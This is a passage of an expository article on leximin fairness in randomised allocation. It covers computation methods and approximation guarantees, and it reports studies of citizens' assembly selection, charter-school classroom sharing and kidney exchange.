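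The ordered-sums method also works for a group that can't use lotteries, but its programs then need whole-number variables and may take much longer to solve. Engineers also need leximin when services compete for network capacity, and *Telecommunications network design and max-min optimization problem* (Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski, 2005) discusses algorithms for that case.

### Too many outcomes to list

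Both methods use one variable for every outcome. If the outcomes are the ways to give 20 items to 5 people, there are 5²⁰ of them, or about 95 trillion. A best lottery never needs more than *n* + 1 allocations, or six in this case, as Kawase and Sumita (2020) point out in *On the Max-Min Fair Stochastic Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, but finding those allocations is difficult.

Merging equivalent outcomes helps a little. In the classroom problem, it matters which schools get rooms in an acceptable building, but not which acceptable building they get. With 10 schools and 50 buildings, merging reduces up to about 10¹⁷ assignments to at most 1,024 sets of schools, but the number of sets still doubles with each additional school.

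Column generation avoids listing every outcome. We start with a few outcomes, solve the linear program for those, and obtain the dual weights. Then we search all the outcomes for the one with the highest weighted sum of utilities. If its sum is above the current *M*, we add the outcome and solve again. Otherwise, the weights prove that *M* can't be improved, even by adding the outcomes we left out.

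The table applies this to the club with five members, starting with only Tuesday and Wednesday.

| Evenings included | Highest lowest chance | Weights | Best weighted sum on any evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue, Wed | 0 | 1 on member 5 | 1, on Mon |
| Mon, Tue, Wed | 1/3 | 1/3 each on members 3, 4 and 5 | 2/3, on Thu |
| Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu | 1/2 | 1/2 each on members 3 and 5 | 1/2, so stop |

The final lottery picks Monday or Thursday with equal probability. No other lottery gives everyone an expected utility of 1/2, so all five members' expected utilities are fixed, even though three of the members have zero weight.

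With four evenings this saves no work, but the same steps can handle trillions of outcomes if we can find the highest weighted sum without checking each one. Kurokawa and colleagues do this with an integer program, a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses a similar program, and starts from a lottery that is already fair ex ante. Integer programs can take extremely long to solve in the worst case, though they were fast enough for the classroom problem.

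Column generation usually ends with a lottery over very few outcomes. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, study this in citizens' assemblies, whose organisers draw a panel at random from a pool of volunteers. Leximin determines only each volunteer's chance of selection, and many lotteries over panels can produce the same chances. Column generation picks one of these lotteries more or less by accident, and because it uses few panels, certain volunteers may nearly always serve together. De Azevedo and Gölz suggest keeping the chances fixed and choosing the unique lottery with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability over panels as evenly as possible.

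### Repeated calls to a utilitarian solver

A utilitarian solver finds the outcome that maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Hartman and colleagues prove that any solver that handles all non-negative weights can also be used to find a leximin lottery, with a number of calls that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size.

Kawase and Sumita had already done this for maximin when the outcomes are allocations of goods. They ask how much total probability is needed to give everyone an expected utility of at least 1 if the probabilities don't have to add up to one. Suppose there is a single item, worth 2 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Ana needs a probability of 1/2 and Ben needs 1/3, for a total of 5/6. Dividing both by 5/6 gives a proper lottery, with chances of 3/5 and 2/5, in which each person's expected utility is 6/5.

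The dual of this program has one weight per agent and one constraint per outcome, which requires the outcome's weighted sum of utilities to be at most 1. There may be trillions of constraints, but for any given weights, one call to the utilitarian solver either finds an outcome that violates its constraint or shows that none does. The ellipsoid method uses these answers to narrow down a region that contains the best weights. At each step, it tests the region's centre and cuts away part of the region according to the answer. After polynomially many cuts, the region is small enough to stop. The lottery needs only the outcomes that the solver found along the way, so an ordinary linear program over those outcomes can compute their probabilities.

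Hartman and colleagues use this procedure within the ordered-sums method. At each step, they guess a target for the next sum and calculate the smallest total probability that would reach it without reducing the earlier sums. If the total is above one, the target is too high. Otherwise, they try a higher one. Any leftover probability goes to an outcome worth 0 to everyone. The method therefore requires nonnegative utilities, and they leave open whether a similar method works for chores or costs.

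### When a lottery is easier to find than a single outcome

Suppose two people agree that seven items are worth 31, 27, 22, 19, 14, 9 and 8, and that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. The single allocation that is best for whoever gets less gives one person the items worth 31, 19 and 14 and the other person the rest, for totals of 64 and 66. Finding it takes some trial and error, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard. But a leximin lottery is easy to find. Letting one coin toss decide who gets all seven items gives each person an expected utility of 65.

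The same contrast holds when people value the items differently, as long as utilities are still additive, meaning that each person's utility is the sum of the values of the items they receive. We can then maximise a weighted sum of utilities by giving each item to the person with the highest weighted value for it. This makes the utilitarian solver very fast, so Hartman and colleagues' method finds a leximin lottery in polynomial time.

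For single allocations, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than half of the highest possible lowest utility, and the best known guarantees are much weaker, according to *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The paper's algorithm guarantees a fraction proportional to 1/√*n* for *n* agents.

The lottery is easier to compute partly because it only has to balance expected utilities, so it may give one person all seven items. A group that also cares about the result can't use the method to find a good single allocation, and whether a utilitarian solver can help find one is an open question. Extra fairness conditions can also remove the computational advantage. Kawase and Sumita show that if nobody may prefer another person's chances to their own, finding the best maximin lottery can be NP-hard even when it takes polynomial time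 without this condition.

Randomising doesn't make the computation easy when the utilitarian problem is itself hard. Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi (2025), in *Fairly Wired*, consider a power station that can't supply every household at once. Each household needs a fixed amount of power and gets no benefit from less. Its utility is the share of time for which it is connected. Suppose seven households need 31, 27, 22, 19, 14, 9 and 8 kilowatts, and the station can supply 65, half of the total. If everyone were connected at least half the time, average use would be at least 65, so the station would have to supply exactly 65 at every moment. No group of these households needs exactly 65 kilowatts, so somebody must be connected less than half the time. In general, deciding whether everyone can be connected half the time is as hard as deciding whether the households can be divided into two groups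 with equal total needs. Kurokawa and colleagues use the same argument to show that their classroom problem is NP-hard.

### Settling for approximately leximin

For the power station, maximising a weighted sum means choosing the most valuable set of households that fits within the supply. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best answer. For such cases, Hartman and colleagues define an approximate version of leximin. For a number *α* between 0 and 1, a lottery is an *α*-leximin-approximation if its expected-utility vector ranks at least as high under leximin as *α* times the vector of every other lottery.

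Multiplying a lottery's vector of expected utilities by *α* gives what people would expect if the group cancelled the lottery with probability 1 − *α* and everyone then got nothing. Hartman and colleagues prove that if the utilitarian solver always reaches at least a fraction *α* of the best weighted sum, their method finds an *α*-leximin-approximation. This yields lotteries as close to leximin as we like, in this sense, for events that must admit whole groups and for cities that choose which projects to fund. *Fairly Wired* obtains the same result for power networks without loops.

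The definition guarantees the worst-off agent at least *α* times the highest minimum expected utility that any lottery can achieve, but it may do little for anyone else. Hartman and colleagues compare it with two stricter definitions, using four sorted vectors and *α* = 0.9. The first, from the same group's earlier paper *Leximin Approximation* (2023), rejects a vector if another vector has a *k*-th entry more than 1/*α* times as large and is at least as large in every earlier position. The second requires every entry to be at least *α* times the corresponding entry of the leximin-best vector.

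| Sorted vector | Hartman and colleagues | *Leximin Approximation* | Entry by entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 100) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| (9, 9, 90) | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| (9, 50, 50) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| (8, 1000, 1000) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Hartman and colleagues' definition would also accept (9.1, 9.1, 9.1), because it ranks above (9, 9, 90), although the best-off agent gets 9.1 instead of 100. The other two definitions would reject it. That seems a large loss, since leximin is supposed to improve more than the lowest utility.

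The stricter definitions are harder to satisfy. *Leximin Approximation* shows that if we can solve each program in the ordered-sums method to within a factor *α*, the final result meets its definition with the factor

*α*²/(1 − *α* + *α*²),

which is about 0.89 when *α* is 0.9 and 1/3 when *α* is 1/2. But the programs after the first are difficult to solve even approximately. Hartman and colleagues report that they tried to do so for several NP-hard problems without success, which is why they turned to the weaker definition.

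Their method also covers submodular utilities, under which an item adds no more value to a bundle than to any smaller bundle contained in it. A second umbrella, for example, is worth less than the first. A known deterministic algorithm reaches at least half the best weighted sum for such utilities, so the method gives a 1/2-leximin-approximation in polynomial time. A randomised algorithm reaches a fraction 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 per cent) of the best sum with high probability, and using it gives a (1 − 1/*e*)-leximin-approximation with high probability. If the randomised algorithm fails, the method still returns a valid lottery, but it may be worse.

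No polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 63 per cent for all submodular utilities unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution, which few computer scientists expect. Kawase and Sumita prove this by considering *n* agents with identical utilities. Suppose a lottery takes the allocation with the highest total utility and assigns its bundles to the agents by a random rotation. Each agent then expects 1/*n* of that total, and no lottery can give all of them more. So a method that guaranteed everyone more than 63 per cent of this amount would produce a lottery whose average total utility is more than 63 per cent of the highest total. At least one allocation in that lottery would also exceed 63 per cent, and finding such an allocation was already known to be NP-hard.

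## What has leximin done in real allocation problems?

Organisers of citizens' assemblies have used leximin to choose dozens of real panels. Researchers have tested it for school classrooms and kidney exchanges in simulations based on real data. In all three cases, an agent's expected utility is the chance of getting a seat, a set of rooms or a transplant. This treats a seat or a transplant as worth the same to everyone, so the studies can't show whether leximin gives too much to people with little at stake.

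### Seats in citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people, chosen partly by lot, who discuss a public question and recommend a policy. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. The organisers invite thousands of people at random. Typically 2 to 5 per cent volunteer, and the organisers draw the panel from these volunteers.

Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more readily than others. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, to make the panel resemble the population. These quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. If 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel that must have ten of each, the graduates' chances average 1/8 and the non-graduates' average 1/2.

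The number of seats is fixed, so the volunteers' chances add up to the same total under every lottery. The utilitarian rule therefore ranks all lotteries equally, and leximin can't lower total utility, however large the groups are.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) compared a leximin program, LEXIMIN, with an earlier selection program, LEGACY. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had been using LEGACY. LEGACY fills the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seem unlikely to cause a quota violation later. This usually produces a valid panel, but it doesn't control anyone's chance of being on it.

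The comparison used data from ten real panels in Europe and North America. The table shows five of them. The equal chance is the number of seats divided by the number of volunteers.

| Volunteers | Seats | Equal chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN | LEXIMIN running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% | 1 second |
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% | 20 seconds |
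| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% | 3 minutes |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% | 1 minute |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% | 67 minutes |

In nine of the ten panels, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 per cent of the chance each volunteer would have if all were equally likely to be selected. In the median panel, 46 per cent of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anybody had under LEXIMIN.

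The people LEGACY was least likely to select mostly belonged to several overrepresented groups. Such people are more likely to volunteer, but Flanigan and colleagues show that this is unlikely to make their overall chance of serving fair. In the median panel, LEGACY's lowest selection chance was less than a hundredth of the average. To make up for that, these people would have to volunteer 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average response rate is at least 2 per cent.

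By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to choose more than 40 panels, and organisations in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium had also adopted it. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the leximin lottery into a list of 1,000 panels and used lottery machines to draw a three-digit number. Volunteers could check their chances by counting how many of the panels they were on.

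### Volunteers who are certain of a seat

Leximin raises the lowest chances even if doing so guarantees someone else a seat. Suppose a panel of ten must have five graduates and five non-graduates, and five urban and five rural members. The volunteers are 49 urban graduates, 25 rural graduates, 25 urban non-graduates and one rural non-graduate. To meet both quotas, a panel must have equal numbers of urban graduates and rural non-graduates, so it can include an urban graduate only if it includes the one rural non-graduate.

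If the rural non-graduate has a chance of *q*, each urban graduate has a chance of *q*/49. Leximin sets *q* to 1 because the urban graduates have the lowest chances. The Nash rule also sets *q* to 1.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a rule called Goldilocks, which tries to avoid chances that are too low or too high. It minimises

highest chance / equal chance + equal chance / lowest chance.

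Here the equal chance is 0.1, so for any *q* above about 0.19 the score is 10*q* + 4.9/*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 0.7.

De Azevedo and Gölz propose another alternative, Maxentropy, which gives every valid panel the same probability. One could do this by repeatedly drawing sets of ten volunteers at random until a set met the quotas, but the program uses a faster method.

| Rule | The rural non-graduate | Each urban graduate | Each of the other 50 |
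|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin and Nash | 100% | 2.0% | 16% |
| Maxentropy | 74% | 1.5% | 17% |
| Goldilocks | 70% | 1.4% | 17% |

In 2026, de Azevedo and Gölz collected data from 86 real panels and compared the rules on the 47 panels that had results for every rule. The table gives averages over those 47 panels. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all chances are equal.

| | Leximin | Goldilocks | Maxentropy | LEGACY |
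|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance | 8.0% | 7.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Highest chance | 97.5% | 95.8% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.478 | 0.505 |

As expected, leximin has the highest minimum chance and the highest maximum chance of the four methods. But the median maximum chance is 100 per cent under all four, so leximin is often not the reason someone is sure of a seat. Maxentropy's average minimum chance is also misleadingly high, since its median is only 0.8 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for leximin.

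The differences are larger when the quotas allow more choice over who is selected. In four of the nine real panels that Baharav and Flanigan studied, the quotas guaranteed somebody a seat. In the other five, the highest chance leximin gave anyone was between 1.1 and 3.5 times the lowest maximum that any rule could achieve. Goldilocks reduced the largest ratio to about 1.4, but in doing so lowered the worst-off volunteers' chance by 30 per cent. In seven of the nine panels, Goldilocks came within 10 per cent of the best possible values for both the lowest and the highest chance.

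The Nash rule did poorly in the same test. The highest chance it gave anyone was the same as leximin's in eight panels and only slightly lower in the ninth, but the lowest chance was between 45 and 90 per cent of leximin's.

The data also support the complaint that expected utilities don't show who wins together. The few panels that column generation uses tend to be less varied than they could be. When de Azevedo and Gölz used the highest-entropy lottery that gives each person the same chance as leximin, the average number of different combinations of features on a panel rose by about 10 per cent. They also removed one quota at a time, such as the one for age, and checked how often the panels still met it. The lotteries from column generation often had no chance of producing a panel that did. Organisers can fix this by choosing a different lottery that keeps everyone's chances the same.

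### Lying to fill a quota

Volunteers report their own features, and organisers can't check all of them. If one of the 49 urban graduates claims to be a rural non-graduate, there appear to be two rural non-graduates, so a panel can include two urban graduates. Leximin then always selects both apparent rural non-graduates and two urban graduates. The liar's chance of selection rises from 2 per cent to 100 per cent. The same lie raises it from 1.4 to 49 per cent under Goldilocks, and from 1.5 to 57 per cent under Maxentropy.

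Barring people from outcomes they claim to dislike doesn't help prevent lying here, because all the volunteers want a seat and the lie is about which panels meet the quotas.

In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) found leximin "highly manipulable" in this way. De Azevedo and Gölz report that under both leximin and the Nash rule, a liar may still raise their chance of selection by almost 1, even as the pool grows. Minimising the highest chance of selection limits this gain much better, but often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance.

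Goldilocks is a compromise between these extremes. Baharav and Flanigan prove that if every combination of features is common among the volunteers, *c* liars among *n* volunteers can raise one liar's chance under Goldilocks by at most an amount proportional to √*c*/*n*. Under leximin, the gain can be proportional to *c*/*n*. If the pool quadruples and the share of liars stays the same, the limit for Goldilocks halves, while the possible gain under leximin doesn't shrink.

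The researchers also tested a simpler lie on real data, in which one volunteer claims the most underrepresented value of each feature. They used maximin in place of leximin because it runs faster and behaves similarly when volunteers lie. In two panels, the liar gained far less under Goldilocks than under maximin. In a third, the quotas made some seats certain, but enlarging the pool by copying every volunteer reduced the liar's gain under Goldilocks and not under maximin.

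De Azevedo and Gölz prove that Maxentropy also limits what people can gain by lying as tightly as possible, under assumptions similar to those of the 2024 study by Flanigan, Liang and colleagues. Goldilocks has also been proven optimal, but under different assumptions, so we can't tell from these theorems which one resists lying better.

People who run assemblies told Baharav and Flanigan that some volunteers misreport, usually acting alone and claiming to belong to a more marginalised group, especially when the claim is hard to check. These are anecdotes, so we can't tell from them how common misreporting is, but leximin rewards this kind of lie most.

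### Classrooms for charter schools

Kurokawa and colleagues designed their leximin method for a large Californian school district. State law requires districts to share their buildings fairly with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Because leximin is strategyproof in this problem, the main practical worry is how much it wastes.

Waste could mean leaving classrooms empty, which utilities don't measure directly, or giving fewer schools all the rooms they need, which lowers total utility. Leximin can cause the second kind of waste without the first. Suppose one building has ten free rooms, ten small schools need one room each, and 100 large schools need all ten. Leximin gives all ten rooms to each large school with probability 1/101, and one room to each of the small schools together with probability 1/101. Every room is always in use, but the district serves only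 about 1.1 schools on average, when it could serve ten.

Other rules share this problem. Any rule that gives each of the 110 schools at least a 1/110 chance must admit a large school with probability at least 100/110, so it serves at most about 1.8 schools on average. As examples of this kind get larger, the fraction of the maximum that such rules achieve falls towards zero.

For classrooms there is a guarantee. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that leximin allocates, on average, at least a quarter of the largest number of rooms that any allocation could use. The idea is easiest to see with one building of *c* rooms. Suppose one possible draw fills only *t* rooms, fewer than half:

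1. Every school left out of that draw needs more than *c* − *t* rooms, since otherwise it would fit.
2. Any other draw must include one of those schools, because leaving them all out again could only repeat the first draw or waste rooms. So every other draw fills more than *c* − *t* rooms.
3. The first draw has probability at most 1/2. If it were more likely than that, a school it leaves out would have a lower chance than the schools it admits, and leximin would shift some probability to that school.

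The average is therefore at least halfway between *t* and *c* − *t*, which is *c*/2. With several buildings, the proof gives a bound half as large, *c*/4.

Kurokawa and colleagues conjecture that leximin always fills, on average, at least half as many rooms as could be filled, and they found no counterexample in millions of random cases. No guarantee above one half is possible. Suppose a building has 200 rooms, one school needs all of them, and 100 other schools need 101 each. Only one school fits at a time, so leximin gives each a 1/101 chance and fills about 102 rooms on average, and in larger versions of this example the share filled approaches one half.

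Leximin did far better in simulations than in these worst cases. Kurokawa and colleagues used the district's historical data to generate how many rooms each school needed and how many each building had free, and ran 500 simulations for each number of schools, up to 300. On average, the number of schools served and the number of rooms filled were each at least 98 per cent of the maximum possible. With 300 schools, more than any American district has, the program took just over three minutes.

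I expect leximin to lose more where space is scarcer. The simulations had between five and twenty buildings for every school, in line with two Californian districts, so schools may not have competed much. A district with few suitable buildings could be more like the examples above.

The district never put the method into use. It asked schools for their preferences in January 2015 to compare leximin's allocations with those its staff made by hand, but ended the collaboration that April without telling the researchers why. Calling the method a "lottery" had made it easier to understand, but the word had negative connotations and raised legal objections, even though many charter schools admit their own pupils by lottery.

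### Kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible. Kidney exchange programmes let these patient-donor pairs swap donors, usually two or three pairs at a time. A donor with no particular patient in mind can also start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient.

Kidney exchange programmes use software to find a set of exchanges that, for example, includes as many patients as possible. Several sets may tie, and which one the software returns then depends on technical details unrelated to the patients. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) uses leximin to choose a lottery over the tied sets. A patient-donor pair has utility 1 if the chosen set includes it and 0 otherwise.

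Leximin would reduce the number of transplants if it could also choose smaller sets of patients. In one of their examples, patient 1 can get a kidney only in a three-way exchange with patients 2 and 3. Patients 2 and 3 could instead join separate three-way exchanges, which would give kidneys to four other patients. The first option gives three transplants and the second gives six. Patients 2 and 3 get a kidney either way, so the choice is between helping patient 1 and helping the four others.

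| Rule | Probability of the larger set | Average number of transplants |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 6 |
| Nash | 4/5 | 5.4 |
| Leximin | 1/2 | 4.5 |

This is the objection that leximin ignores numbers, in a case where lives are at stake. It doesn't show up in the main experiments because Chang and colleagues allow only sets that include the maximum number of patients. Under that restriction, patient 1 would have no chance, so the total stays at its maximum only because leximin doesn't protect some patients.

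Protecting them need not reduce the number of transplants much. Chang and colleagues prove that any patient who could take part in a two-way or three-way exchange belongs to some set with at most three fewer patients than the maximum. In about half of their test cases, allowing sets with at most one fewer patient was enough to give every such patient some chance. The largest sets had about 47 patients on average, so losing one patient would mean roughly 2 per cent fewer transplants at most.

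Chang and colleagues tested leximin on 25 cases from the records of an American programme, the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation. Each case had 200 pairs and ten donors who could start chains. They compared leximin with the usual software and with a simple heuristic that shuffles the order of the variables and constraints before the software runs. With chains and exchanges of up to three pairs, leximin gave about a one-in-five chance to pairs that the usual software almost always excluded. Finding the lottery took about ten seconds on a laptop.

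Shuffling the names of the pairs before entering them achieved much of the same improvement. Leximin still moved 2.7 per cent of the total probability from pairs with better chances to pairs with worse ones, apparently compared with shuffling. Programmes could also get nearly the same effect as the heuristic by shuffling, which changed the chances by less than two percentage points on average.

A single round exaggerates the unfairness, because pairs who miss out can try again. Chang and colleagues therefore also simulated 25 monthly rounds, with new pairs arriving each time. In these rounds, the software maximised a weighted score that included medical factors and time already spent waiting. The table gives waiting times in months.

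| Method | Average wait, two-way only | Longest tenth wait at least, two-way only | Average wait, up to three-way | Longest tenth wait at least, up to three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual software | 3.71 | 11.10 | 2.94 | 8.03 |
| Shuffling | 3.53 | 10.43 | 2.80 | 7.45 |
| Leximin | 3.52 | 10.43 | 2.80 | 7.46 |

All three methods matched almost exactly the same number of patients, so the shorter waits didn't mean fewer transplants. But the waiting times leave out patients who were still waiting at the end, who may be the worst off.

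Over many rounds, shuffling did as well as leximin. Shuffling gives excluded pairs a new chance every month, and a programme can adopt it without computing a lottery. Chang and colleagues still consider leximin useful as a benchmark for measuring how close a simpler method comes to the fairest lottery available.
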